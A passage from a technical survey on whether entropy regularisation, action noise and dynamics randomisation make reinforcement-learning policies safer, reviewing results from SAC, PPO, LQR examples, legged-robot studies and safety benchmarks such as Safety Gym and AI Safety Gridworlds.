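$$\frac{e^{-p/\tau}}{3 + e^{-p/\tau}}.$$

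With a penalty of 10 and a temperature of 2, this is about 0.2%. At a temperature of 10, it is about 11%. The result depends on the ratio of penalty to temperature, so a high enough temperature overcomes any fixed penalty.

Massiani and colleagues prove that, for any temperature, a large enough penalty brings the probability of every unviable action below any chosen level $\delta$, and brings the rest of the policy as close as desired to the solution with the hard constraint. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions and deterministic dynamics. Even a small $\delta$ may be unsafe in a long episode. With a 0.2% chance of falling at each step, an agent that spent 1,000 steps beside the cliff would have an almost 90% chance of falling.

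The mode of the policy, which always takes the most probable action, avoids this problem because an unviable action is never the most probable one once $\delta$ is small enough. Switching off the randomness therefore makes the policy safe here, whereas it led to unlimited damage in the two-action example from Castellano and colleagues.

In practice, choosing the penalty is difficult. If the agent receives it only on reaching a failure state, discounting shrinks it between the fatal mistake and the failure. With $\gamma = 0.95$, a delay of 45 steps reduces the penalty to about a tenth of its size, so it has to be about ten times as large to have the same effect. Massiani and colleagues note that the required penalty grows exponentially with this delay, and warn that a very large penalty can make neural-network training unstable.

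### Testing the mode under action noise

Their first experiment used a small grid with a three-cell cliff in the bottom row and a target column on the right. They computed the optimal policies directly, without SAC. When they removed the moves into the cliff, higher temperatures made the most likely path longer and moved it further from the cliff. When the policy maximised only entropy, with no reward, it headed for the top corners. An agent that started on the left went to the top left and stayed on that side, although in the target column it could have chosen freely among all moves for ever.

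In a second version, the agent could fall and received a penalty for doing so. It then stayed in the cliff for the rest of the episode, with no step penalty and all four moves still available, so it kept collecting the maximum entropy. The fall penalty had to outweigh this benefit. Policies became safer as the fall penalty grew and less safe as the temperature grew, and the smallest fall penalty that made the policy's mode safe depended on the temperature.

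For the noise tests, Massiani and colleagues trained SAC on two standard simulated tasks:

- In Pendulum, the agent starts upright and gets more reward the closer it leans to an angle of 40°. Its motor is too weak to hold that angle, and tilting to 90° counts as a failure, with a penalty of 90.
- In Hopper, a one-legged robot earns reward for hopping forward and for staying upright. Losing its upright posture counts as a failure. The paper gives the penalty as 500 in its text and 300 in its table of settings.

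They trained 25 policies at each of ten fixed temperatures from 0.1 to 1.0. They added no external noise during training, though SAC still sampled actions from its own stochastic policy. For the test, they took the mode of each policy, added a fresh uniform disturbance to its action at every step, and ran 100 episodes.

The table gives the average share of episodes without a failure at four of the temperatures. "Half" means a disturbance of up to half the largest control the agent can apply, and "full" means a disturbance of up to that largest control.

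| Temperature | Pendulum, no noise | Pendulum, half | Pendulum, full | Hopper, no noise | Hopper, half | Hopper, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 16% | 0% | 93% | 31% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 42% | 100% | 54% | 14% |
| 0.8 | 100% | 100% | 63% | 100% | 92% | 42% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 100% | 61% | 89% | 83% | 48% |

On Pendulum the effect is large and fairly regular. Policies trained at a temperature of 0.1 lean the pendulum far towards the target, and it falls when the noise pushes it. Policies trained at higher temperatures keep it closer to upright, which earns less reward but leaves more room for error.

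The Hopper results are less clear. At half-strength noise, a temperature of 0.3 did no better than 0.1, and policies trained with identical settings often differed widely. At a temperature of 1.0, the mode failed in 11% of episodes even without noise. At high temperatures, some policies also learned to stand still and collect the reward for staying upright. Massiani and colleagues call this arguably the most robust behaviour, but it fails the task. The averages in the table combine policies that stand still with ones that hop, so they overstate how safely the robot can hop.

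The improvement has a second possible explanation. In these two tasks an episode ends at the first failure, so a policy that fails loses all its future entropy reward. Massiani and colleagues acknowledge that this acts as an extra penalty, which grows with the temperature. The extra penalty could be large. A completely random torque on Pendulum has an entropy of $\ln 4$ per step, which at a temperature of 1 and a discount factor of 0.99 adds up to about 139, more than the explicit penalty of 90. No policy that balances the pendulum could be that random, but even part of this sum would be a strong incentive to stay upright.

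The incentive can also reverse, because the entropy of a continuous action can be negative. A Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.1 has an entropy of about −0.88, so a policy that precise loses reward at every step and could gain by ending the episode early. *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?* (2022) describes this effect on the tendency to end episodes as a general problem with entropy rewards. The grid experiment avoids this confound because the agent continues to receive the entropy reward after a fall. The Pendulum and Hopper results may combine both effects, and the published tests do not separate them.

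### A theorem about return

Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, proved a formal link between entropy and robustness, but it concerns return. They showed that training with an entropy reward maximises a lower bound on the policy's worst-case return when an adversary can change the environment's dynamics within a limit.

To get the guarantee for a reward $r$, one has to train on a different, more pessimistic reward:

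$$\bar r = \frac{1}{T}\ln r + \mathcal{H}[s'|s,a],$$

where $T$ is the length of the episode and the second term is the entropy of the next state. All rewards must be positive. The logarithm makes low rewards hurt more: the difference between 1 and 0.01 becomes a difference of 4.6 instead of 0.99. The second term favours places where the environment is already random, since an adversary has less to exploit there. If the environment is equally noisy everywhere, this term is constant and can be left out. Otherwise it is hard to estimate, which Eysenbach and Levine list as a limitation.

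The adversary can make large changes to a few transitions or small changes to many. For discrete actions, the total change it is allowed is at least as large as the policy's total entropy over the episode, so a more random policy is guaranteed to be robust to larger changes. In one experiment, a robot had to push a puck to a goal, and the puck was suddenly moved partway through. Policies trained at every temperature did well when the puck was not disturbed, but only those trained at the highest temperature could handle large disturbances.

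None of this limits the number of constraint violations, because the theorem contains no cost. The delivery robot would count as robust because its return drops only from 100 to 97 on a slippery floor, even though its cost triples. Subtracting a penalty from the reward for each collision would help only partly, since the guarantee would still cover the total return, and good performance elsewhere can offset a collision. Massiani and colleagues distinguish their own aim from this theorem in the same way.

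Eysenbach and Levine also kept their SAC policy random after training, whereas Massiani and colleagues switched the randomness off. This randomness helped when Eysenbach and Levine placed a new obstacle in the puck's path. The policy from TD3, an algorithm without an entropy reward, almost always hit the obstacle because it always used the same route, while the SAC policy used many routes, some of which still worked.

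Adding noise to a finished policy is not a good substitute for entropy training. In a navigation task with penalised regions, the entropy-trained policy was precise near those regions and more random in open space. Eysenbach and Levine found that Gaussian noise could also get an ordinary policy around a new obstacle, but the noisy policy then entered the penalised regions.

### Why the result may not carry over to PPO

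SAC's entropy reward and PPO's optional entropy bonus both encourage entropy, but only SAC counts future entropy as part of an action's value. PPO adds the policy's entropy in the current state to its objective and computes its advantages from the ordinary rewards. Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017) explain in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning* that a bonus of this kind ignores how an action affects entropy at later steps.

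At a temperature of 1, the inner ten-step path earns 2 less reward than the edge path but gains 2.88 more entropy, so it is better by 0.88 under SAC's objective. The optimal policy takes it with probability $1/(1+e^{-0.88})$, or about 71%, and the mode always takes it. PPO's advantages don't include the 2.88, so with the same weight on its bonus, the inner path would be worse by 2. PPO would then settle at a probability of $1/(1+e^{2})$, or about 12%, for the inner path, and its mode would always take the edge path.

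PPO can still learn to avoid the edge in the way SARSA does. The bonus keeps the policy somewhat random, so the agent sometimes falls, and those falls lower the ordinary advantages of the edge path. This only happens if the bonus is strong enough to keep the policy making dangerous moves. Schulman, Chen and Abbeel used a weight of 0.01 in their Atari experiments. At that weight, with a penalty of 10, a well-trained policy would step off the cliff with a probability of around $e^{-1000}$. It would walk along the edge without ever falling in training, and so would not learn what happens when the motors are less reliable.

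Those Atari experiments compared the two kinds of entropy term in A2C, a simpler policy-gradient algorithm. Including future entropy gave the same or slightly better scores. The games had no safety constraint, so these results provide little evidence about violations.

Leaving out future entropy can be an advantage. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) presents a small task in which SAC learns the wrong action and PPO learns the right one. The agent first chooses between a good state and a bad one. In the good state, an action between −0.1 and 0.1 gives a reward of 1, and any other action gives −20. In the bad state, every action from −1 to 1 gives −1.

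The best plan is to go to the good state and act precisely, but at a temperature of 1, the entropy term heavily penalises precision. A policy confined to an interval of width 0.2 has an entropy of at most $\ln 0.2 \approx -1.61$, so the good state is worth about $1 - 1.61 = -0.61$. In the bad state the policy can be completely random, with an entropy of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, so that state is worth about $-1 + 0.69 = -0.31$. SAC therefore learned to go to the bad state.

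This is the same problem as a penalty that is too small for the temperature. By the same calculation, the policy would favour the good state if the penalty for the bad state were more than about 1.3 instead of 1. The example still shows that entropy can draw a policy towards a state it cannot recover from, if all actions there are equally bad and the penalty is too low. Zhang and colleagues saw a similar contrast with a simulated quadrotor that had to follow a path. SAC learned quickly with simplified physics but always failed with a more realistic model, where PPO could succeed.

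In *Proximal Policy Optimization for Amortized Discrete Sampling*, Zykova-Myzina, Gritsaev and colleagues (2026) derive Ent-PPO, a version of PPO that uses the full entropy objective. It includes future entropy in the advantages and adds a term to each update that accounts for how the policy's entropy changes as its weights change. Without that term, results were similar when PPO made 4 passes over each batch of data, but clearly worse with 16 or 32. They used Ent-PPO to sample from probability distributions, including distributions over molecular graphs, and did not train it under a safety constraint.

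It is also unclear how much of the benefit depends on the full objective. *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?* tested a version of SAC that leaves entropy out of the action values and uses it only when updating the policy, which is closer to what PPO does. Its performance and robustness to changes in the environment were comparable to or better than ordinary SAC's. If the same were true of constraint violations, PPO's simpler bonus might be enough, at a suitable weight. But in Massiani and colleagues' explanation, the policy stays away from the constraint because the action values include future entropy, which this version of SAC leaves out. Running their Pendulum and Hopper tests on this version, and on PPO with and without future entropy, would show whether future entropy is needed.

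## When does noise in the dynamics help?

Noise changes the best policy near a cliff because a random push does more harm there than in open space. Many control tasks have no such hazard, and in some of them an engineer can make the simulated gusts much stronger without changing the best policy. The effect depends on how the noise enters the dynamics, and a system with one state variable is enough to show why.

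### Additive and multiplicative noise

Consider a balancing robot whose tilt at step $t$ is $x_t$. Its motor applies a correction $u_t$, and a random gust $w_t$ with mean zero and variance $W$ arrives at every step:

$$x_{t+1} = a x_t + u_t + w_t.$$

With $a = 1.2$, an uncorrected tilt grows by 20% per step. The gust is additive noise because its size does not depend on the policy's actions. Suppose the policy observes the tilt exactly, applies the correction $u_t = -k x_t$, and incurs a penalty of $q x_t^2 + r u_t^2$ at each step. This is the linear-quadratic regulator problem, and a rule of this form is optimal for it.

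Substituting the correction gives $x_{t+1} = (a-k)x_t + w_t$. If $|a-k| < 1$, the variance of the tilt settles at a value $X$ that satisfies $X = (a-k)^2 X + W$. Solving for $X$ gives the average cost per step:

$$J(k) = W\,\frac{q + r k^2}{1-(a-k)^2}.$$

$W$ multiplies the whole expression, so doubling $W$ doubles the cost of every $k$ and leaves the best $k$ unchanged. Training with stronger gusts therefore raises the cost but produces the same controller.

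Now suppose that the motor is unreliable and delivers $(1+\delta_t)u_t$, where $\delta_t$ is random with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. This is multiplicative noise: a large command brings a large disturbance. It adds $\sigma^2 k^2 X$ to the variance of the next tilt, and the average cost becomes

$$J(k) = W\,\frac{q + r k^2}{1-(a-k)^2-\sigma^2 k^2}.$$

The new term penalises large values of $k$. If corrections carry no penalty of their own ($r = 0$), the best value is $k = a/(1+\sigma^2)$. With $a = 1.2$, the best $k$ is 1.2 for a noiseless motor ($\sigma = 0$) and 0.96 for one with $\sigma = 0.5$, so the noise makes the best policy correct more gently.

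Training with the unreliable motor produced a gentler policy, which is much more tolerant of motors that are too strong and slightly less tolerant of motors that are too weak. Suppose the real motor is $g$ times as strong as the simulated one. The robot stays stable as long as $|1.2 - gk| < 1$, so the original policy, with $k = 1.2$, tolerates any $g$ between 0.17 and 1.83, while the gentler policy, with $k = 0.96$, tolerates any $g$ between 0.21 and 2.29.

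The result for additive noise depends on linear dynamics and a quadratic cost. Under those assumptions, a gust adds the same expected amount to future costs wherever the robot is, so it doesn't make one state preferable to another. Those assumptions fail if there is a cliff, because a gust can then add more to expected future costs near the edge than far from it.

More noise can cause more violations even where the best policy stays the same. With $k = 1.2$, each correction cancels the whole tilt, so the next tilt equals the latest gust. If the gusts have a standard deviation of 1 and the safety limit is a tilt of 3, the robot exceeds the limit on 0.27% of steps. If the real gusts are twice as strong, it exceeds the limit on 13% of steps. Training with the stronger gusts would not help, because no controller can cancel a gust before it arrives.

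### Doyle's example

In the one-dimensional example, the policy could see the exact state. When a controller must instead estimate the state from a noisy sensor, the optimal controller can be extremely fragile, as John Doyle showed in 1978 with a small linear system. Venkataraman and Seiler (2018), in *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, used a version of his example to ask whether reinforcement learning has the same problem.

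The system has two state variables and one sensor, which measures only the first. Without control, it is unstable. The optimal controller has a gain margin of 0.9802 to 1.0007, meaning that the system stays stable only if the ratio of the motor's actual strength to its assumed strength is in that range. A motor 0.1% too strong or 2% too weak makes the system unstable. By contrast, optimal controllers with full access to the state have provably good margins.

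Venkataraman and Seiler then searched for a policy by gradient ascent on four parameters, starting from 30,000 random points. They computed the rewards and gradients exactly, whereas PPO estimates them from simulated runs. The search worked well, and the best policy had a cost 8.3% higher than the optimal controller's. But that policy was almost as fragile as the optimal controller, with a gain margin of 0.9633 to 1.0109.

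In this example, training with stronger gusts shrinks the margins further. The optimal controller consists of an estimator, which works out the state from the sensor readings, and a feedback rule, which turns the estimate into a command. As in one dimension, the feedback rule does not depend on the strength of the gusts, but the estimator does. Stronger gusts make the estimator's predictions less reliable, so it follows each sensor reading more closely, and here that makes the whole loop more sensitive to errors in the motor's strength. Raising the penalty for deviating from the target, another way an engineer might try to get a more careful controller, also shrinks the margins.

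Randomly varying the motor's strength widens the margins. Venkataraman and Seiler multiplied each command by $1+\delta$, drawing $\delta$ uniformly between $-b$ and $b$ once per round of data collection. Because the factor stays fixed within a round, this is closer to domain randomisation than to the unreliable motor in the one-dimensional example. With $b = 0.1$, the simulated motor can be up to 10% too strong, so a policy that fails when the motor is 0.1% too strong would fail in almost half of the runs.

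Twenty policies were trained at each of five perturbation levels, from none to $b = 0.4$, and compared by disk margin. The disk margin is a number $m$ such that the system tolerates any gain between $1/m$ and $m$, along with a matching range of timing errors. The average disk margin and the cost both rose with the level of perturbation.

The same held in a simplified model of a flexible aircraft, where the optimal controller had a disk margin of only 1.0091. Over 25 training runs without perturbation, the policies' disk margins ranged from 1.0131 to 1.31, although all came close to the optimal cost. Fragile and fairly robust policies score almost the same on the ordinary objective, so chance partly determines which kind training produces.

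An unstable system eventually crosses any limit on its state, so a gain margin is relevant to safety. But a stable controller can still break a limit, as the balancing robot's did in strong gusts, and the gain margin does not measure how often this happens.

### The Indoor-Training Effect

*The Indoor-Training Effect* (Bono, Madan and colleagues, 2025) reports several cases where training with noise did not help, even though the noise in the test had exactly the same distribution.

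They rebuilt Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout on small grids and listed every possible state, so that they could change the transition probabilities directly. Let $p_{ij}$ be the probability of moving from state $i$ to state $j$ after a given action, and $|S|$ the number of states. Before each game, they drew a random number $\delta_{ij}$ for every transition, including impossible ones, and replaced the probability with

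$$\frac{|S|\,p_{ij} + \delta_{ij}}{|S| + \sum_j \delta_{ij}}.$$

The draws came from a normal distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.1 (low noise) or 0.5 (high noise). Bono and colleagues then tested two agents in the noisy game, one trained in that game and the other in the game without noise. They named the effect after a tennis player who prepares for a windy outdoor match by practising indoors.

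The main experiments used Q-learning and SARSA, each with two exploration methods. Each agent trained for 1,000 games, and the results are averages over 500 agents. On the hardest of the three Pac-Man grids, with a randomly moving ghost, the agent trained without noise earned more reward for both algorithms, both exploration methods and both noise levels. In Pong and Breakout, it did at least as well as the agent trained with noise. A supplement extends the Pac-Man tests to DQN, which is Q-learning with a neural network, but no experiment used PPO. The study covers 60 environments (33 for Pac-Man, 18 for Pong and 9 for Breakout) and reports the effect in "several cases", but doesn't give the overall share.

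No policy can beat the noisy game's optimal policy in that game, so the agent trained with noise must have failed to find that policy. The noise formula may be why. Most pairs of states have no transition between them in the ordinary game, so the noise mainly adds jumps to arbitrary states. For example, Pac-Man and the ghost might both land in a distant corner in a single step. If the program sets negative probabilities to zero, about 4% of moves end in a random state at low noise and about 17% at high noise.

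Suppose that a share $\varepsilon$ of moves ends in a random state, whatever the agent does, and let $\bar V$ be the average value of all states. The value of action $a$ in state $s$ is then

$$r + \gamma\Big[(1-\varepsilon)\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,V(s') + \varepsilon \bar V\Big].$$

The last term is the same for every action, so it doesn't affect the choice. The best policy is therefore the best one for the ordinary game with a discount factor of $\gamma(1-\varepsilon)$, which is 0.86 instead of 0.9 at low noise. Training with these jumps teaches the agent almost nothing new about which action to take, but it makes the value estimates less reliable. The jumps resemble the additive gusts on the balancing robot in this respect.

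Jumps can still help by taking the agent to states it would otherwise rarely visit. Bono and colleagues measured the share of state-action pairs that only one of the two agents had tried, and found that it was larger, on average, in the games where training with noise worked better. *Look Around!* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, reports that the rank correlation between this share and the advantage of training with noise was 0.43 for Pac-Man and 0.26 for Pong, so exploration accounts for only part of the difference. Bono again used tennis to explain the idea to MIT News, saying that a player who has practised only forehands indoors will struggle if the outdoor game also requires backhands.

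The effect also appeared with more natural changes. When tested on two Pac-Man grids against ghosts that sometimes teleport, agents trained against randomly moving ghosts did better than agents trained against the teleporting ghosts. All of these comparisons use total reward, which combines food, time and deaths, so we cannot tell from them which agent died less often.

### Random forces on legged robots

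A real robot differs from its simulator in more systematic ways. Its body may be heavier than the simulated one, or its motors may respond more slowly, and such errors last for the whole episode.

In *Learning and Deploying Robust Locomotion Policies with Minimal Dynamics Randomization*, Campanaro, Gangapurwala and colleagues (2024) compared brief and lasting disturbances on ANYmal C, a four-legged robot. They adapted random force injection, which was first used on robot arms and adds a new random torque to each joint at every control step. They also tried a random torque offset that stays constant throughout an episode. A mixed version applied the step-by-step torques to half of the simulated robots and the offsets to the other half. The paper does not name the learning algorithm.

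Campanaro and colleagues tested the robot on climbing randomly generated stairs in a different simulator, changing one physical property at a time and running 50 attempts for each setting. An attempt failed if the robot fell or moved forward less than 2.5 metres in eight seconds. When they varied the mass of the body from 22 to 65 kg (27 kg in training), the offset and the mixed version had a success rate 53% higher on average than the step-by-step torques. With an unmodelled robotic arm on the robot's back, the advantage was about 61%.

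The offset pushes on a joint steadily, as extra weight does. If the step-by-step torques are uniform between −20 and 20 newton-metres, their average over 100 steps is typically about 1 newton-metre, while an offset of 15 newton-metres does not average out. Giving every robot both kinds of disturbance led to a success rate about 12% worse on mass changes than the mixed version.

Random forces can also produce unwanted behaviour. When Campanaro and colleagues pushed the robot's body with random forces of more than 5 newtons, the robot learned to bounce on all four legs at once. This gait resisted disturbances well, but it wasted energy and was unsuitable for the real robot, so the team applied the noise only to the joints. *Reinforcement Learning for Versatile, Dynamic, and Robust Bipedal Locomotion Control* (2024) reports a similar trade-off on a two-legged robot, where random pushes in training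 could improve real-world robustness but were hard to tune and complicated training.

### Does a robot need randomised physics?

Dynamics randomisation, as robot researchers often call domain randomisation, became a common way to prepare legged robots for the real world. Xie, Da and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamics Randomization Revisited*, questioned whether it was necessary. They trained PPO policies for Laikago, a four-legged robot, without randomising the physics. Using these policies, the real robot walked, trotted and paced without further training.

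These policies still trained with exploration noise, because PPO sampled actions from a Gaussian with a fixed standard deviation of about 0.08. Xie and colleagues switched this noise off for the tests. The policies already tolerated larger errors than those engineers usually randomise. In simulation, the trotting robot could carry an extra 9 kg and tolerate a delay of 17 milliseconds, while the real delay was below 4 milliseconds.

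Xie and colleagues then looked for designs that did fail on the real robot and tested whether randomisation could make them work. One design gave the policy no measurement of the body's velocity, and the other made the joints four times as stiff. The randomised versions varied joint stiffness, mass by up to 20%, inertia by up to 50%, and delay from 0 to 20 milliseconds. The table gives the largest disturbance in simulation under which the robot stayed balanced for more than ten seconds, averaged over three policies.

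| Policy | Added mass | Delay | Sideways push | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pacing, standard design | 20 kg | 17 ms | 43 N | Worked |
| Pacing, no velocity measurement | 18 kg | 12 ms | 22 N | Failed |
| Pacing, no velocity measurement, randomised | 9 kg | 38 ms | 13 N | Failed |
| Trotting, standard design | 9 kg | 17 ms | 50 N | Worked |
| Trotting, stiff joints | 18 kg | 17 ms | 18 N | Failed |
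| Trotting, stiff joints, randomised | 8 kg | 41 ms | 12 N | Failed |

Randomisation greatly increased tolerance for delay, which the real robot hardly needed. It cut tolerance for added mass by about half, even though mass was one of the randomised properties, and also reduced resistance to pushes. With only three policies per row, the smaller differences are uncertain (the 18 kg for stiff joints has a standard deviation of 12 kg), but randomisation clearly did not provide general robustness. Adding sideways pushes to the training did not fix the policy without velocity measurements either, because it could not measure the sideways drift it needed to correct.

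Randomising one relevant property worked better. When Xie and colleagues varied only the delay in the standard design, the delay the policy could tolerate rose from 17 to 32 milliseconds, in simulation and on the real robot. They recommend randomising a property only when there is evidence that the simulator models it inaccurately.

Full randomisation also made the standard trotting policy slower, cutting its top speed from 1.1 to 0.9 metres per second. Domain randomisation maximises the average return over the sampled conditions, and a policy with no information about the current condition must use one behaviour for all of them. Suppose a fast gait gets a return of 10 on a normal robot and 0 on an overloaded one, which falls, while a slow gait gets 7 on both. If half of the simulated robots are overloaded, the fast gait averages 5, so the policy learns the slow gait and uses it on normal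 robots too. The fast gait has the higher average only if fewer than 30% of the robots are overloaded.

The range and frequency of the samples therefore matter. Xu, Ma and Li (2022), in *Quantification before Selection*, argue that uniform sampling can make a policy too conservative, partly because an untrained policy learns little from very hard conditions. Their method trains PPO more often on conditions where its value estimates are least accurate, and on those rarely sampled before. In four simulated walking tasks, the method gave more robust returns than several alternatives, including uniform sampling.

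Noise is also no substitute for a reasonably accurate simulator. *Sim-to-Real* (2018), an early study of a four-legged robot, compared a basic simulator, the same simulator with random perturbations, and an improved simulator with perturbations. Only the controllers trained in the improved simulator performed about as well in reality as in simulation.

### Disturbances that depend on the robot's state

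A wrong mass or a wrong motor model can be rewritten as an extra force. Suppose a robot's real mass is $m(1+\xi)$ instead of $m$. Newton's law for a force $F$ and acceleration $\ddot x$ then becomes

$$m\ddot x = F - \xi m \ddot x.$$

The extra mass acts like a force that opposes every acceleration. This force varies with the robot's motion, but its relationship to acceleration stays the same for the whole episode.

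Cha, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, derive the general version of this equation for a walking robot. Randomising physical parameters can produce only the extra forces that the simulator's equations allow. To get a wider variety, they use a small neural network that takes the robot's state and outputs a disturbance torque for each joint and a force on the body. The network is never trained. The simulator draws its weights at random at the start of each episode, so the rule for the disturbance is arbitrary but stays fixed within an episode. Only half of the simulated robots receive the disturbance.

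They used PPO to train policies for TOCABI, a humanoid robot that is 1.8 metres tall and weighs about 100 kg. They compared their method with domain randomisation and with a version of random force injection that also varied the motors' strength. Each test covered 2,048 simulated episodes of 20 seconds, first with physical parameters in the ranges used to train with domain randomisation, then with those ranges widened by 10%.

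| Training method | Failures in the training range | Failures in the wider range |
|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | 5.9% | 10.5% |
| Random force injection | 17.7% | 22.1% |
| State-dependent torques | 0.3% | 1.6% |

Policies trained with state-dependent torques did much better in this test than those trained with domain randomisation, even though only the latter had trained with the same varied masses, pushes and sensor noise. Training noise evidently does not have to vary the same parameter as the later change if it disturbs the robot's motion in a similar way.

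A second test added springs to the joints, which none of the policies had encountered. The target speed was 0.8 m/s. Policies trained with domain randomisation collapsed or stood still, those trained with random force injection reached 0.06 m/s, and those trained with state-dependent torques reached 0.36 m/s. Domain randomisation may have been a weak baseline here, since its policies reached only 0.42 m/s without the springs. On the real robot, all three methods worked on a laboratory floor. On a soft gym mat, all the policies trained with state-dependent torques completed the walk, as did some of those trained with random force injection, but every policy trained with domain randomisation fell.

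These results fit the simpler examples. Varying the motor's strength widened the margins for errors in that strength, and a lasting offset prepared ANYmal for a lasting load, but gusts and random jumps did little or made things worse. Noise in the dynamics helps when it acts on the system in the same way as the later change and the policy has the sensors and control it needs to respond.

The robot studies come closest to measuring safety, because a fall is an unsafe event. If falling is the only hazard, the failure rate is the share of episodes that violate the constraint. In Cha and colleagues' wider test, the success rate for state-dependent torques dropped only from 99.7% to 98.4%, but the failure rate rose more than fivefold, from 0.3% to 1.6%.

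None of these studies shows whether noise reduces constraint violations, because none trained a policy under a separate cost budget or counted other hazards. A robot that never fell in testing could still walk into someone. Under a budget, PPO-Lagrangian could also undo any extra caution from the noise by lowering its penalty once the cost fell below the limit.

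## How do benchmarks test robustness and safety together?

A benchmark can show whether training noise prevents violations only if it changes the robot's conditions in a controlled way and counts unsafe events separately from the reward. Few of the standard suites do both on the same task. The suites also differ on whether a policy may train under the changed conditions before the test, which affects what a good score means.

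### AI Safety Gridworlds

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduces eight safety problems on grids of at most 10 by 10 cells. In most of them, the agent loses 1 point per step, gets 50 for reaching a goal, and has at most 100 steps.

Every environment has a reward function, which the agent observes and learns from, and a performance function, which also takes safety into account and is hidden from the agent. In one environment, a box blocks the way to the goal, and the shortest route pushes it into a place from which the agent can't push it back. The reward doesn't reflect this, but the performance function subtracts 5 points if the box ends up against a wall and 10 if it ends up in a corner. Leike and colleagues call this a specification problem, because the reward leaves out something the designers want. In the four robustness problems, the two functions are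 identical, and the difficulty comes from something else, such as a test environment that differs from the training environment.

This hidden score combines task performance and safety in one number, so an agent that does nothing can score worse than one that reaches the goal unsafely. Under a cost budget, the inactive agent would usually satisfy the constraint.

One robustness problem, the lava world, tests how an agent handles a change in its environment. The agent learns to cross a lava lake by a bridge, and in the test the bridge is one cell higher or lower. Training must not include the shifted versions, because an agent that had practised on many lava lakes would not need to generalise far. Leike and colleagues suggest that the agent could either watch the lava and react to it, or learn a route that stays as far from the lava as possible. Agents trained with action noise near a cliff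 also learn to keep their distance from the hazard.

"AI Safety Gridworlds" tested A2C and Rainbow, an off-policy algorithm that extends DQN. After a million training steps, the average return on test layouts where the lava had shifted was −78.5 for A2C and −72.5 for Rainbow. Some agents ran straight at the lava, and others bumped into the same wall for the whole episode. These 2017 results are for small networks with two layers of 100 units, and the tests did not include PPO or training with action randomisation.

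Another problem changes the agent's own randomness. On its way to a gold coin worth 50, the agent can drink whisky worth 5. Drinking raises its exploration rate to 0.9, so most of its moves become random and it takes much longer to reach the coin. The best plan is to walk around the whisky. Rainbow drank it, but when Leike and colleagues replaced Rainbow's Q-learning update with a SARSA update, the agent learned to avoid it. As on the cliff, Q-learning values the state after drinking as if the agent could then walk straight to the coin. (A2C doesn't explore in this way, so it did not take part.)

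If the whisky caused action randomisation instead, and Rainbow stored the actions it selected rather than those executed, Q-learning would learn to avoid the whisky, just as it would learn the detour around the cliff.

Only one of the eight environments, island navigation, has an explicit safety constraint. The agent receives its distance from the nearest water, and it must keep that distance above zero even while learning. Neither algorithm had a mechanism for using the constraint, and both stepped into the water more than 100 times before learning to reach the goal.

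### Safety Gym and Safety-Gymnasium

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) brought constraints to simulated robots with continuous controls. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, describes its three robots: a simple point, a car and a four-legged robot. Each robot's task is to reach a goal, press a button or push a box. The suite has 18 environments with hazards and 9 without.

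The cost counts the steps on which the robot does something unsafe, such as entering a marked danger zone, touching a fragile vase or hitting a moving object. The environment's settings determine which of these events count. In the easier goal task with hazards, for example, hitting the only vase adds nothing to the cost. Researchers using the suite also set their own cost budget, and the widely used figure of 25 comes from the original experiments.

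Safety Gym places the hazards and the goal at random at the start of every episode, which prevents a policy from memorising one safe path. Training and test layouts come from the same distribution, with no separate test set. The suite therefore tests whether a policy stays safe in new layouts, but it does not vary the robot's mass or motors. Ray and colleagues suggest a harder test in which a policy moves from an environment with few hazards to one with many.

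*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt and extended the suite. It added robots, more realistic camera images, multi-agent tasks, and tasks that reward a robot for moving faster but impose a speed limit. It also adjusted the point and car robots to stop them from oscillating too much, so costs measured on the two suites are not directly comparable.

Researchers can add noise to either suite with a short program that alters each action before it reaches the simulator. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) did this in Safety-Gymnasium for policies trained without the noise, and also varied mass, friction, control delay and layout for one of the robots.

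### Suites with built-in disturbances

*safe-control-gym* (Yuan, Hall and colleagues, 2021) includes disturbances in the benchmark. The suite contains a cart that balances a pole and two simplified drones, one that moves only vertically and one that moves in a vertical plane. The tasks are to hold a position or follow a path. Researchers can disturb the actions or sensor readings with continuous random noise, a sudden lasting change or a brief pulse. They can also apply outside forces, such as wind, and randomise masses and lengths. All of these can be present in training, testing or both.

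A constraint in safe-control-gym is a function of the state $x_i$ and the control input $u_i$ that must satisfy

$$c(x_i, u_i) \le 0 \quad \text{for every step } i.$$

If a cart has to stay within 1 metre of the centre, then $c = |x| - 1$, where $x$ is its position. At 1.2 metres, $c$ is 0.2, which is a violation even if the cart returns immediately. This constraint is much stricter than a limit on average cost.

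*Benchmarking Robustness of Reinforcement Learning Approaches using safe-control-gym* (Glossop, 2022) used the suite to test PPO, SAC and two adversarial methods under many disturbances, but it compared them only on how well they balanced the pole and did not measure constraint violations.

Google's Real-World RL suite adds constraints and perturbations to standard simulated tasks, such as balancing a pole or making a humanoid walk. According to Yuan and colleagues, it can disturb actions, observations and rewards, and vary physical parameters such as mass. Its constraints apply to the system's state.

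The largest of these collections, *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), has more than 60 tasks. It groups disturbances by whether they change what the agent observes, the action it executes, or the environment. The disturbances can be random or adversarial, and can occur at every step or only occasionally. Nine tasks have safety constraints, such as a speed limit or a requirement not to fall. For these tasks, the suite lists noise in the observations, actions and rewards, but no changes to the dynamics.

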